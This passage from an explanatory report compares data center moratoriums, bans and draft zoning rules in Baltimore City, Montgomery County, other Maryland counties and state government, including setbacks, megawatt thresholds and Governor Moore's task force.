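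Porter also told the commission that her bill "does not greenlight data centers" and would block unwanted projects "at every step of the way." Maryland law makes that hard to promise because, as at Dickerson, harm that a data center would cause anywhere is not enough to refuse one. The state's courts have followed that rule since *Schultz v. Pritts* (1981). It generally also binds a council deciding on a single property, so Baltimore's council could not refuse a data center just because voters disliked it.

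The bill could still block many projects if it set firm limits on things like noise, generator exhaust and distance from homes, but published accounts mention no such limits. They also don't describe any finding in the health equity assessment that would require the council to refuse a project. Without such a requirement, the assessment would give the council better information, but the council could still decide either way.

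The Planning Commission only advises the council, so the bill could proceed even though the commission refused to support it. The commissioners did accept Porter's recommendation to include a health equity assessment in the city's study. The study already had to cover public health, and the assessment should add detail about which neighborhoods would bear the harm. WMAR reported that the study is due in March 2027, which fits the later of the two possible schedules for the moratorium.

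The council's Land Use and Transportation Committee took up the bill on September 24, and residents again objected, according to CBS News' *Baltimore residents push back on proposed data center bill* (2026). The next day, Opilo wrote that the council was still weighing new regulations. It is unconfirmed whether the committee has voted since, and the city is not known to have released interim findings from its study.

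### The Community Law Center's stricter draft

The Community Law Center and Councilwoman Odette Ramos took a different approach. Their draft would allow data centers only in industrial and Office Industrial Campus zones, and only with the zoning board's approval, center attorney Christina Schoppert Devereux told Shen. Developers would also have to follow rules on setbacks, screening, lighting, noise, vibration, generators and fuel storage.

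Its definition covers "a building or group of buildings," so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a campus into small facilities. It also covers a data center that serves only its owner, such as a university's.

The draft has a separate class for "accessory" data centers, which support another use on the same site and draw no more than 1 megawatt. The zoning board could approve them only in EC-2 zones, one of the city's two types of educational campus zone. The center was giving legal help to neighbors of Johns Hopkins' new AI institute, so it probably had the university in mind. One megawatt would power fewer than 10 of the newest AI server racks. The data center Hopkins opened at Bayview in 2015 was designed for 2 megawatts, which is too much for this class.

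This part of the draft needs work because it could be read strictly as banning server rooms in hospitals and downtown offices, which would fall outside the EC-2 zones. The main definition applies only to "large amounts of data," which might exclude an ordinary server room, but that phrase is too vague to rely on. Montgomery County's planners had recommended an exemption for such rooms.

Limiting data centers to industrial land would protect fewer people in Baltimore than in a suburban county, because much of the city's industrial land is next to homes. The setbacks would therefore matter a great deal, but the published summary doesn't include the distances.

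Devereux argued in March that another year of study would add nothing. The center had already consulted experts, followed guidelines from the Southern Environmental Law Center and borrowed language from other Maryland jurisdictions. Council President Zeke Cohen answered that state officials, his colleagues and advocates needed time to work out the best approach for Baltimore. In May, he told the committee that the whole year should be spent "with everyone in good faith, working together," WCBM reported.

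Both had a point. Rules on fencing, lighting and noise don't depend on local research, and the council could have adopted the center's draft and revised it later. But Baltimore would still need local research to learn how much spare capacity its water pipes and substations have, and which neighborhoods could least tolerate more diesel exhaust. Cohen's answer would have been stronger if he had explained why the city couldn't adopt basic siting rules while it studied the rest.

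By August, opponents of data centers were the ones asking for more study. Hillary Gonzalez, the Hopkins critic who had wanted Cohen to get the university's promise in writing, urged the commission to let planners finish their work before the council acted on Porter's bill. This is consistent with the center's position, because the center wanted to keep data centers out of most of the city right away and Porter's critics feared that her bill would create a way to let them in.

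Ramos had not commented on the draft when Shen wrote about it in March, and whether she has introduced it is unconfirmed.

### The case for a permanent ban in Baltimore

Many opponents of Porter's bill want no data centers at all. *Baltimore residents fight City Council over controversial data center bill* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes one who compared the bill to a plan for admitting only "the right vampires" and asked, "What if we just did 'No vampires'?" Some opponents accepted that Porter meant well but thought the council had come to see data centers as inevitable. Protesters had already called for a ban at a rally outside City Hall on June 29.

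A ban would spare residents from fighting projects one at a time. Under a conditional use system, a developer can pay lawyers and engineers to support every application, while neighbors have to organize and find their own experts for each hearing. A ban also wouldn't depend on the city to measure noise or check generator records for decades.

A permanent ban would also be easy to write. The council has already prohibited large data centers for one year, so it could pass an ordinance removing the end date. This would be difficult in some states, such as Pennsylvania, where courts generally require each municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere. Maryland's courts have not adopted such a broad rule, which should make a ban easier to defend, though a developer could still argue that it was arbitrary.

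The evidence for a ban is weaker. A single data center with air cooling and modern generators would probably do only modest local harm, but a ban would treat it the same as one with dirty generators next to a school. A ban would also have little effect on household electricity bills, and the city would give up tax revenue that could be substantial at Baltimore's high rates. If the council kept the 10-megawatt threshold, smaller data centers could still open without any special rules.

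Residents who distrust the city's enforcement may still prefer a permanent ban. The study could help settle the question by examining how well Baltimore enforces its existing limits on noise and pollution. A later council could repeal even a permanent ban, and the state legislature could override it.

### What Montgomery County first proposed

The sponsors of ZTA 26-01 began by rejecting a ban. In their January letter, printed with the Montgomery County Council's introduction of the measure, they criticized both communities that let the industry build wherever it wanted and those that put up "insurmountable barriers." They drew on rules from Prince George's and Frederick counties and proposed to allow data centers as a conditional use in Montgomery County's three industrial zones.

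The most restrictive standard was an extra 500-foot setback for any data center on land that abutted a residential, rural residential or mixed commercial and residential zone. The text added 500 feet to "each minimum setback," which would apply to every side of the lot, not just the side facing homes. Suppose a developer wanted a square building 300 feet on a side, with a footprint of 90,000 square feet. The lot would have to measure at least:

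500 + 300 + 500 = 1,300 feet on each side, or about 39 acres.

Berbert and colleagues, the county's planners, found that industrial properties next to one of those zones average 4.16 acres and that few, if any, could fit a data center. Only 264 of the county's 896 industrial properties would have needed the extra setback, but the others are small as well, and half of all industrial properties are an acre or less.

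The rule also did not apply to industrial land across a street from homes, even though that land might be closer to the homes than land that shares a boundary with them. The planners suggested that the council consider a flat distance from any residential zone instead. A 500-foot buffer would cover all or part of 703 properties and take up 1,261 of the county's 3,211 industrial acres.

That leaves 1,950 acres, which may be the source of Mo-Co Alliance's claim that the original measure "would have opened 2000 acres of the county to data centers." The claim is misleading because developers could already apply almost anywhere under the cable system rules, so the measure would have reduced the available land. Much of the remaining land was also in lots too small for a large campus. MoCo Monitor's *ZTA 26-01 Would Limit Data Centers to Industrial Zones* (2026), a summary of a June statement by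 Council President Natali Fani-González, put the number of places that could hold a hyperscale data center at one or two. The Dickerson property and the Travilah quarry are the obvious candidates, since they contain 613 acres of industrial land between them.

An applicant would also have had to submit a noise study by an acoustics engineer, plant a year-round screen of trees and shrubs, and use lighting that disturbed wildlife less. Other standards were much vaguer. The applicant would have had to show that it would avoid harm to neighboring properties, streams and parks or minimize it "to the maximum extent practicable." The Montgomery County Coalition to Protect Neighborhoods asked in *Data centers, ZTA 26-01 and Bill 4-26* (2026) who would decide what was practicable and whether it would be the applicant.

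The hearing examiner would have decided, but the criticism was fair. The planners and Atmosphere's lawyers also found the wording too vague. The planners wanted requirements that an inspector could check. For lighting, they suggested replacing "amber or yellow tints" with a maximum color temperature of 3,000 kelvin. Color temperature is a standard measure printed on many light bulbs.

Present (2026), a resident, proposed stricter limits. She wanted the council to allow data centers only in the heavy industrial zone and to make each approval expire after three years unless the examiner renewed it, as the county does for mines. Her zoning limit would still have allowed a data center in Dickerson, which is heavy industrial land. The three-year limit would have given the county strong leverage over an operator that broke its promises, but few lenders would finance a $1.4 billion campus that might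 lose its approval so soon.

### The April amendments

The sponsors proposed tougher standards on April 9, according to the Montgomery County Council's *Press List*. *ZTA 26-01*, drafted by Balcombe, Fani-Gonzalez and Sayles, would extend the 500-foot setback to land next to schools and public parks and require engineers' plans for backup power and water use. Generators would have to meet the federal Tier 4 standard as it stood on August 30, 2024, so a later federal rollback could not weaken the county's rule. The new standards would cover any project that had not received a building permit, including Dickerson.

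The draft prohibited cooling with drinking water. This would have protected the public supply in most of the county, where a developer would have had to use air or find another water source, such as treated wastewater. But Atmosphere already planned to cool the Dickerson campus with river water taken upstream of the drinking-water intakes. For that project, a limit on total withdrawals would have protected the supply more.

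The sponsors relaxed two rules at the same time. They would allow chain-link fences where the public couldn't see them from a road, as Atmosphere had requested. More importantly, the definition would cover only data centers that demand more than 20 megawatts, whereas the January version had no minimum.

A separate draft by Friedson, Balcombe and colleagues, in *ZTA 26-01*, would require a data center, from its first day, either to run entirely on carbon-free electricity or to match its use with carbon-free generation hour by hour. The draft counted solar, wind, nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power as carbon-free. The county's environment department would approve each data center's plan, and the operator would have to keep following it as a condition of zoning approval.

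Hourly matching is much stricter than the annual matching many companies use. A 25-megawatt data center at full power needs 25 megawatt-hours of electricity every hour. Under annual matching, it could buy extra solar power on summer afternoons to offset its use on winter nights. The county's draft would require a source that was producing at night.

The draft did not require that source to be new. A data center might have bought certificates from an existing nuclear plant, such as Calvert Cliffs in southern Maryland, that would have kept running anyway. Fossil fuel plants would then have supplied more of everyone else's electricity, and regional emissions would have risen almost as much as without the rule. Under the draft, each operator would have listed the sources, timing and locations of its power, so the department could have addressed this problem in its regulations.

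The amendments might also have led to a lawsuit. In January, the same sponsors had described energy and water use as beyond the scope of the zoning ordinance. Maryland's highest court held in *Washington County v. Perennial Solar* (2019) that state law overrides local zoning of large solar farms because the Public Service Commission decides where they go. A rule about the power a customer buys is different, but a developer could have argued that the state's control over electricity overrides it too.

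### What July set aside, and who writes the replacement

The council never adopted any of these standards. The July prohibition, which Fani-González and colleagues called an "overriding amendment," replaced the industrial-zone limits, the conditional use process, the setback and the requirements for generators, power and water. It kept a size threshold but raised it from 20 megawatts to 25.

The county's planners and the council will decide where large data centers may go, and council members said in July that their committees would use the pause to work out the standards. The six members who returned after the November election know the earlier drafts. One of the new members, former county executive Marc Elrich, told The Banner in July that he believed it was "possible to do [data centers] right," which suggests he would prefer strict rules to a permanent ban.

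The council is waiting for state and county studies before it writes the new amendment. The Banner reported that Kevin Walton, speaking for a coalition of 20 environmental groups, wants residents and experts to help shape it. No known draft had appeared by early December. The April amendments are the natural starting point because the sponsors of ZTA 26-01, Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, are all still on the council.

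### How the proposals compare

| | Baltimore: Porter's bill | Baltimore: Community Law Center draft | Montgomery: ZTA 26-01 with the April amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | City Council, by ordinance | Zoning board | Hearing examiner |
| **Where allowed** | Not reported | Industrial and Office Industrial Campus zones | Industrial zones |
| **What an applicant must provide or meet** | Health equity assessment and public input | Rules on setbacks, noise, vibration, generators and more | 500-foot setback where required, noise limits, Tier 4 generators, clean power, no drinking water for cooling |
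| **Smaller sites** | No minimum size reported | Up to 1 megawatt as an accessory use, in EC-2 zones | Not covered at 20 megawatts or less |
| **Status** | Before the council in late September | Introduction unconfirmed | Replaced in July |

A council vote makes elected officials answer for each project and is likely to attract more attention than an examiner's hearing. But council members face pressure from developers, unions and campaign donors, and an examiner is better placed to judge conflicting engineering studies. The choice between them matters less than the standards they apply, because clear limits would restrict either decision-maker, while a phrase like "maximum extent practicable" leaves either one wide discretion.

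Small data centers would face the most uncertainty in Montgomery County. The January text barred data centers from using the cable system category, but the April version counted only facilities above 20 megawatts as data centers. A 15-megawatt facility might therefore have been regulated as a cable system, which most zones allow as a conditional use. In the Life Sciences Center zone, the county's use table permits cable systems without a hearing.

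The Montgomery County Department of Permitting Services may have closed that route. On June 12, its letter *Data Centers in Montgomery County* (2026) told the Planning Board to disregard all the department's earlier advice on data centers. The letter said that the zoning code did not list data centers as a use and that the department could decide whether an unlisted use belonged in an existing category. But the department wrote the letter to carry out Elrich's order, which the July law has since replaced, so it is unclear whether the letter still applies. A developer planning a data center below 25 megawatts would probably need a new decision from the department, which now reports to County Executive Will Jawando.

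The planners had a better solution for small sites. They suggested three classes based on floor area, with small facilities under about 20,000 to 25,000 square feet, medium ones up to 150,000 or 200,000, and large ones above that. Larger buildings would need larger setbacks. Food & Water Watch reported that advocates want rules for sites under 25 megawatts, and these classes could provide them without treating a local business's servers like a hyperscale campus. But floor area alone would be a poor test, because a modest building full of AI servers can use as much power as a much larger ordinary one. The county could classify each facility by both floor area and megawatts, then apply the higher class.

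### If a pause ends before new rules pass

Baltimore's moratorium will probably end around June 12, 2027, and the earlier zoning rules will then return unless the council extends it. The original bill took seven weeks to pass, so on the same schedule the council would have to introduce an extension by about April 24. If it again allowed 30 days before the law took effect, it would have to introduce the bill by about March 23, less than two weeks after the study is likely to arrive.

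A gap of a few weeks would do little damage, because a developer would be unlikely to get a permit and start building a large data center in that time. A gap of a year would be much riskier. The council could avoid a gap by passing Porter's bill or the law center's draft, to take effect when the moratorium ends.

Montgomery County's permit pause runs until early 2028, but its zoning prohibition has no end date. S&P Global called the prohibition temporary, which is what its sponsors intend. If the council never agrees on new rules, data centers of 25 megawatts or more will remain illegal in the county, even though the council did not vote for a permanent ban.

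If the council instead finished its rules in early 2027, the permit pause would last about another year unless the council ended it sooner. Developers could use that time for hearings and site plans, so the pause might delay construction by only a few months.

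## What have other Maryland counties and the state done?

At least ten other Maryland counties have paused or banned data centers since June 2025. None of their measures is known to set a minimum size in megawatts, so they probably apply to small data centers that the Baltimore City and Montgomery County laws exempt. The state has not adopted a pause. Governor Wes Moore instead created a task force in September to rate large projects, but its ratings do not appear to be binding. The county pauses may push some projects elsewhere, though nobody is known to have measured this.

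### The county measures

This table compares seven of the ten counties with Baltimore City and Montgomery County:

| Place | Date | Length | Minimum size | What it stops | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick County, first pause | June 2025 | Six months | None reported | New applications, including for substations | None reported |
| Frederick County, second pause | July 1, 2026 | To the end of 2026 | None reported | New permits and approvals | Projects under construction or with certain approvals before June 17, 2025 |
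| Prince George's County, first pause | September 16, 2025 | 180 days, or until new rules | None reported | Permits and subdivision plans | None reported |
| Prince George's County, second pause | July 7, 2026 | Two years, or until new rules | No megawatt figure | Subdivision plans, building and grading permits | None reported |
| Baltimore County | February 2026, extended in September | To January 1, 2027, then one more year | None reported | Permits | None reported |
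| Howard County | June 2026 | To November 2, 2027, or until new rules | None | New development plans | State and local government, changes to approved plans |
| Harford County | June 2026 | Permanent | None reported | Data centers in every zone | None reported |
| Washington County | June 30, 2026 | 12 months | None reported | Accepting, reviewing and approving applications | None reported |
| Anne Arundel County | September 21, 2026 | 15 months | None reported | New data center development | Expansion of existing data centers |
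| **Baltimore City** | May 11, 2026 | One year | 10 megawatts | Data centers in every zone | None reported |
| **Montgomery County** | July 28, 2026 | 18 months for permits, no set end for zoning | 25 megawatts | Building permits, and data centers in every zone | Projects that already had building permits |

The other three are smaller counties. In July, Worcester County (2026), on the Atlantic coast, stopped accepting and issuing permits for 12 months. Its pause also covers cable landing stations, where undersea cables come ashore. Calvert County's commissioners voted for a six-month pause, although many residents at the hearing wanted two years, according to FOX 5 DC's *Calvert County Commissioners unanimously pass 6-month data center moratorium*. Queen Anne's County adopted a 12-month pause on June 4, according to Hoodline's *Queen Anne's County Pauses Data Center Applications* (2026),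 an AI-assisted article.

### Where Baltimore City and Montgomery County are looser

The clearest contrast is with Howard County, where the County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026) defines a data center as "a facility primarily used to house, operate, and maintain computer servers" and related equipment. A private company's 5-megawatt data center would meet that definition but fall below the thresholds in both Baltimore City and Montgomery County.

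The word "primarily" also addresses the Baltimore development agency's concern that the rules could cover hospitals. A hospital exists mainly to treat patients, so a server room would not make it a data center, however much power the campus used. Baltimore could use the word in its permanent rules and keep a low threshold without covering hospitals.

Howard's law also bars the county from considering a data center "under any other approved use" during the pause. Developers there therefore can't use a category like the cable system one, which Terra Energy used at Dickerson and which may still be open to smaller data centers in Montgomery County.

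The pause in Prince George's County applies to "qualified data centers," according to the official summary from Prince George's County Council (2026). Maryland's sales tax law uses the same term for data centers that meet minimum levels of investment and jobs. If the county uses the same definition, its pause leaves out the smallest facilities.

### Where they are stricter

Baltimore City and Montgomery County are stricter on large data centers than most other counties. Both prohibit them in the zoning code, while most of the others only stopped processing applications. Montgomery's prohibition has no end date, so for data centers of 25 megawatts or more it works much like Harford County's permanent ban.

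Harford remains the only Maryland county with a permanent ban, according to *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026). Its council had been considering a 180-day pause when County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed the ban in May, Baltimore Fishbowl reported. The council withdrew the pause and passed the ban 7-0, according to WMAR-2 News. Like Baltimore City, Harford acted early. It had no official proposals pending in May, although the owner of a golf course there had suggested building a hyperscale campus, according to Howard County's analysis of other counties' measures (2026).

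Montgomery also gave pending projects less protection than Frederick County did. Frederick's second pause exempts projects under construction. It also exempts properties that had an approved letter of understanding under the county's public facilities law before June 17, 2025, MeriTalk SLG reported. Such a letter sets out the roads, water lines and other facilities a project needs. If Montgomery had exempted projects with an earlier county approval, Atmosphere could have argued that the 2024 decision on Dickerson qualified.

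Anne Arundel's county council unanimously chose a 15-month pause on new data centers over a ban and let existing ones expand, according to *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban* (Gellman, 2026). That exemption could turn out to be large, because a big addition to an existing site can use as much power as a new data center.

The pauses in Howard and Prince George's counties end early if their councils adopt permanent rules, but Montgomery's is not known to have such a provision.

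### Do short pauses get extended?

Frederick, Prince George's, Baltimore and Montgomery counties each began with a pause of less than a year, and each later extended it or adopted another. Calvert County's six-month pause is too recent to show whether it will be extended or followed by another. No pause that began at a year or more has expired, so it is too early to know whether longer pauses are more likely to end on time.

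County Executive Jessica Fitzwater wanted Frederick County's first six-month pause to stop developers from "rushing data center applications into the process" before new rules passed, according to Frederick County (2025). The pause worked, as the council created a 2,600-acre data center zone that December, about when the six months ran out. More than 21,000 residents signed a petition for a referendum on the zone, but the Maryland Supreme Court blocked the vote, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. Fitzwater announced a second pause the next day, this time to wait for a state study.

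Prince George's County had less reason for delay, because its task force delivered its final report in November 2025, within the council's first 180-day pause. The council still had not passed permanent rules when that pause ended in mid-March. A separate hold by County Executive Aisha Braveboy blocked new permit applications until the council acted in July. The Banner reported that she had extended the hold several times.

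The order expired on December 31, and Braveboy did not sign its extension, *In Support of Recommendations Forthcoming from the Qualified Data Centers Task Force* (2026), until January 23. The gap probably did no harm because the council's pause was still in force. Baltimore City has no second measure to cover a similar mistake.

Alexander Austin, who leads the Prince George's County chamber of commerce, told the county council that it had already spent "an enormous amount of time studying the issue." The task force had reported almost eight months earlier, but council members still disagreed about what to do. The chair, Krystal Oriadha, wanted a full ban and called the two-year pause a compromise. One member voted against the pause because of its length, and others abstained.

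Baltimore County's extension is the most useful example for Baltimore City. The county's original pause was to end 90 days after the council received a Planning Board study, and no later than January 1, 2027, The Banner reported. The study was due on October 1, so the pause would have ended on December 30. A new council was taking office in December and would have had only a few weeks to write the rules.

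Councilman David Marks first proposed six more months, saying "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through it," according to The Banner (2026). The council settled on a year. Baltimore City will also have about three months between its study and the end of its moratorium, but it has no council election until 2028, so its members have less reason to ask for more time.

Baltimore County also has draft rules, which county staff presented in a 51-page report in July. The rules would keep data centers mainly in industrial areas and at least 750 feet from homes. An administrative law judge would review each project proposed in an overburdened or underserved community, and the county would give data centers no financial incentives. It is unconfirmed whether the Planning Board approved the draft in September as planned, but Baltimore City and Montgomery County could use it as a starting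 point.

Several proposed moratoriums also grew longer before they passed. Washington County's commissioners extended a proposed six-month moratorium to one year after residents raised concerns about water and electricity, according to LocalNews1's *Washington County Commission extends data center moratorium to one year*. Montgomery County similarly extended Evan Glass's proposed six-month moratorium to 18 months.

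### The statewide bill and the missing study

A temporary statewide ban on data centers stalled in the House of Delegates in February 2026. It would have prevented any Maryland county from gaining an advantage by continuing to allow them, but it would not have applied in Virginia or Pennsylvania.

Legislators passed a bill ordering a study of how data centers affect air, water, the Chesapeake Bay and the power grid. Moore vetoed the bill, and lawmakers voted overwhelmingly to override him in December 2025, according to The Banner. That left less than nine months before the study's deadline of September 1, 2026.

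It is unconfirmed whether the study has been published, and no findings are known. Any delay would matter most in Frederick County. Fitzwater paused new projects so that the county could read the study first, but her order runs only until the end of 2026, News From The States reported. Montgomery's council, which also planned to use the study, has until early 2028.

The state's Public Service Commission is also still drafting rules on who pays for local power equipment. David Lapp, head of the Office of People's Counsel, said that until such protections exist, "moratoriums are useful," according to Azha in *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*. His argument supports a delay but not a permanent ban, because it no longer applies once the rules are in place.

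### Governor Moore's executive order

Moore once wanted to "supercharge" data centers in Maryland. By this fall, he was trying to balance unions that want the work against environmental and community groups that want tighter rules, according to *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026). His September 23 plan proposed new regulations but no pause or ban.

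The executive order creates a state Data Center Task Force to review projects with an expected peak demand of 25 megawatts or more. The task force will rate each as aligned, conditionally aligned or not aligned with five state priorities. These include making data centers pay their own way, sharing the economic benefits with Marylanders and giving communities a voice, Barnes reported.

The threshold is the same as Montgomery County's and the Utility RELIEF Act's. The task force would therefore review projects of the size Montgomery now prohibits, but not a 15-megawatt data center in Baltimore.

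The ratings don't bind the counties. Local leaders told Barnes that the state review will inform their decisions but not replace them. A governor's order cannot change a county's zoning code, so even the best rating would not make the Dickerson campus legal. A bad rating alone would not stop a project in a county that allows it.

The order could have more influence on state agencies, which the governor can direct. But those agencies generally have to issue a permit to anyone who meets the requirements in state law, which do not include a minimum rating. It is unconfirmed whether the order ties state permits or subsidies to the ratings in some other way.

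Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, issued a stronger order. Under it, the state's environmental agency may review a data center's permit application only if the developer has made a legally binding commitment to state standards and has local approval, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026). It also bans nondisclosure agreements for data center projects.

Environmental groups called Moore's order too vague and asked lawmakers for a statewide pause instead. Steven Findlay of the Sugarloaf association, who read the order twice, compared it to reading quantum physics. The published priorities support the criticism that the order is vague. A developer could say that it "pays its own way" by buying a substation, while a ratepayer advocate would also count the data center's effect on capacity prices. Giving a community "a voice" could mean one public meeting or something close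 to a veto. Until the task force publishes measurable standards, neither developers nor residents can predict how a project will be rated.

### Do pauses push projects into the next county or state?

Developers who can't build in one place have a reason to look nearby, but no known study has counted projects that moved because of a Maryland pause, and there are no known reports of a developer moving one. Aligned left Frederick County in 2023 after a state ruling on generators, so its departure isn't an example.

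The spread of the pauses is weak evidence that counties worry about becoming the next target. Between early June and late July 2026, at least eight Maryland counties adopted a pause or a ban. Howard's law lists the actions of Baltimore, Prince George's and Frederick counties among its reasons. Its council may have feared that Howard would be next, or may only have thought the neighbors had a good idea. All of these counties were also reacting to the same news about electricity bills, in an election year.

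With so many counties closed, a project turned away from one would now have to go farther. The end dates therefore matter, especially for Baltimore City, because the pauses in its only land neighbors, Baltimore County and Anne Arundel County, run until about the end of 2027. If the city let its moratorium expire in June 2027 without new rules, it would be the only one of the three open to large data centers for about six months. Land and power would still limit development there, but the city would be more attractive to developers than it was when it acted first.

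Virginia is the most likely destination outside Maryland, but it is becoming less welcoming. Venable reported that Prince William County and Virginia's Frederick County are drafting amendments to end "by-right" approval, which lets projects that meet the written rules proceed without a local board vote. Loudoun County's attorney warned that a pause there probably could not stop applications that staff approve without a board vote.

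Pennsylvania may be easier for developers to enter despite Shapiro's order, because its municipalities generally can't ban data centers outright. But Pennsylvania shares the PJM grid with Maryland, so a data center there would still affect Maryland's power prices. Oriadha wants national regulation for that reason. "The grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in," she told Azha.

A Gallup survey found that 71 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, Barnes reported. Opponents most often cited water use, energy demand and the loss of farmland. The poll doesn't measure opinion in Maryland, and someone can oppose a data center nearby without wanting the county to ban it. Still, it suggests that a developer refused in one county will probably face opposition in the next.

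A state registry of data centers that starts in January 2027 may provide better evidence. It will list their energy and water use, and could expose developers who file duplicate requests in several places, state Senator Katie Fry Hester told Azha. If a company withdrew from a county with a pause, the registry could show a similar project it registered elsewhere in Maryland, but not one it moved to Virginia or Pennsylvania.
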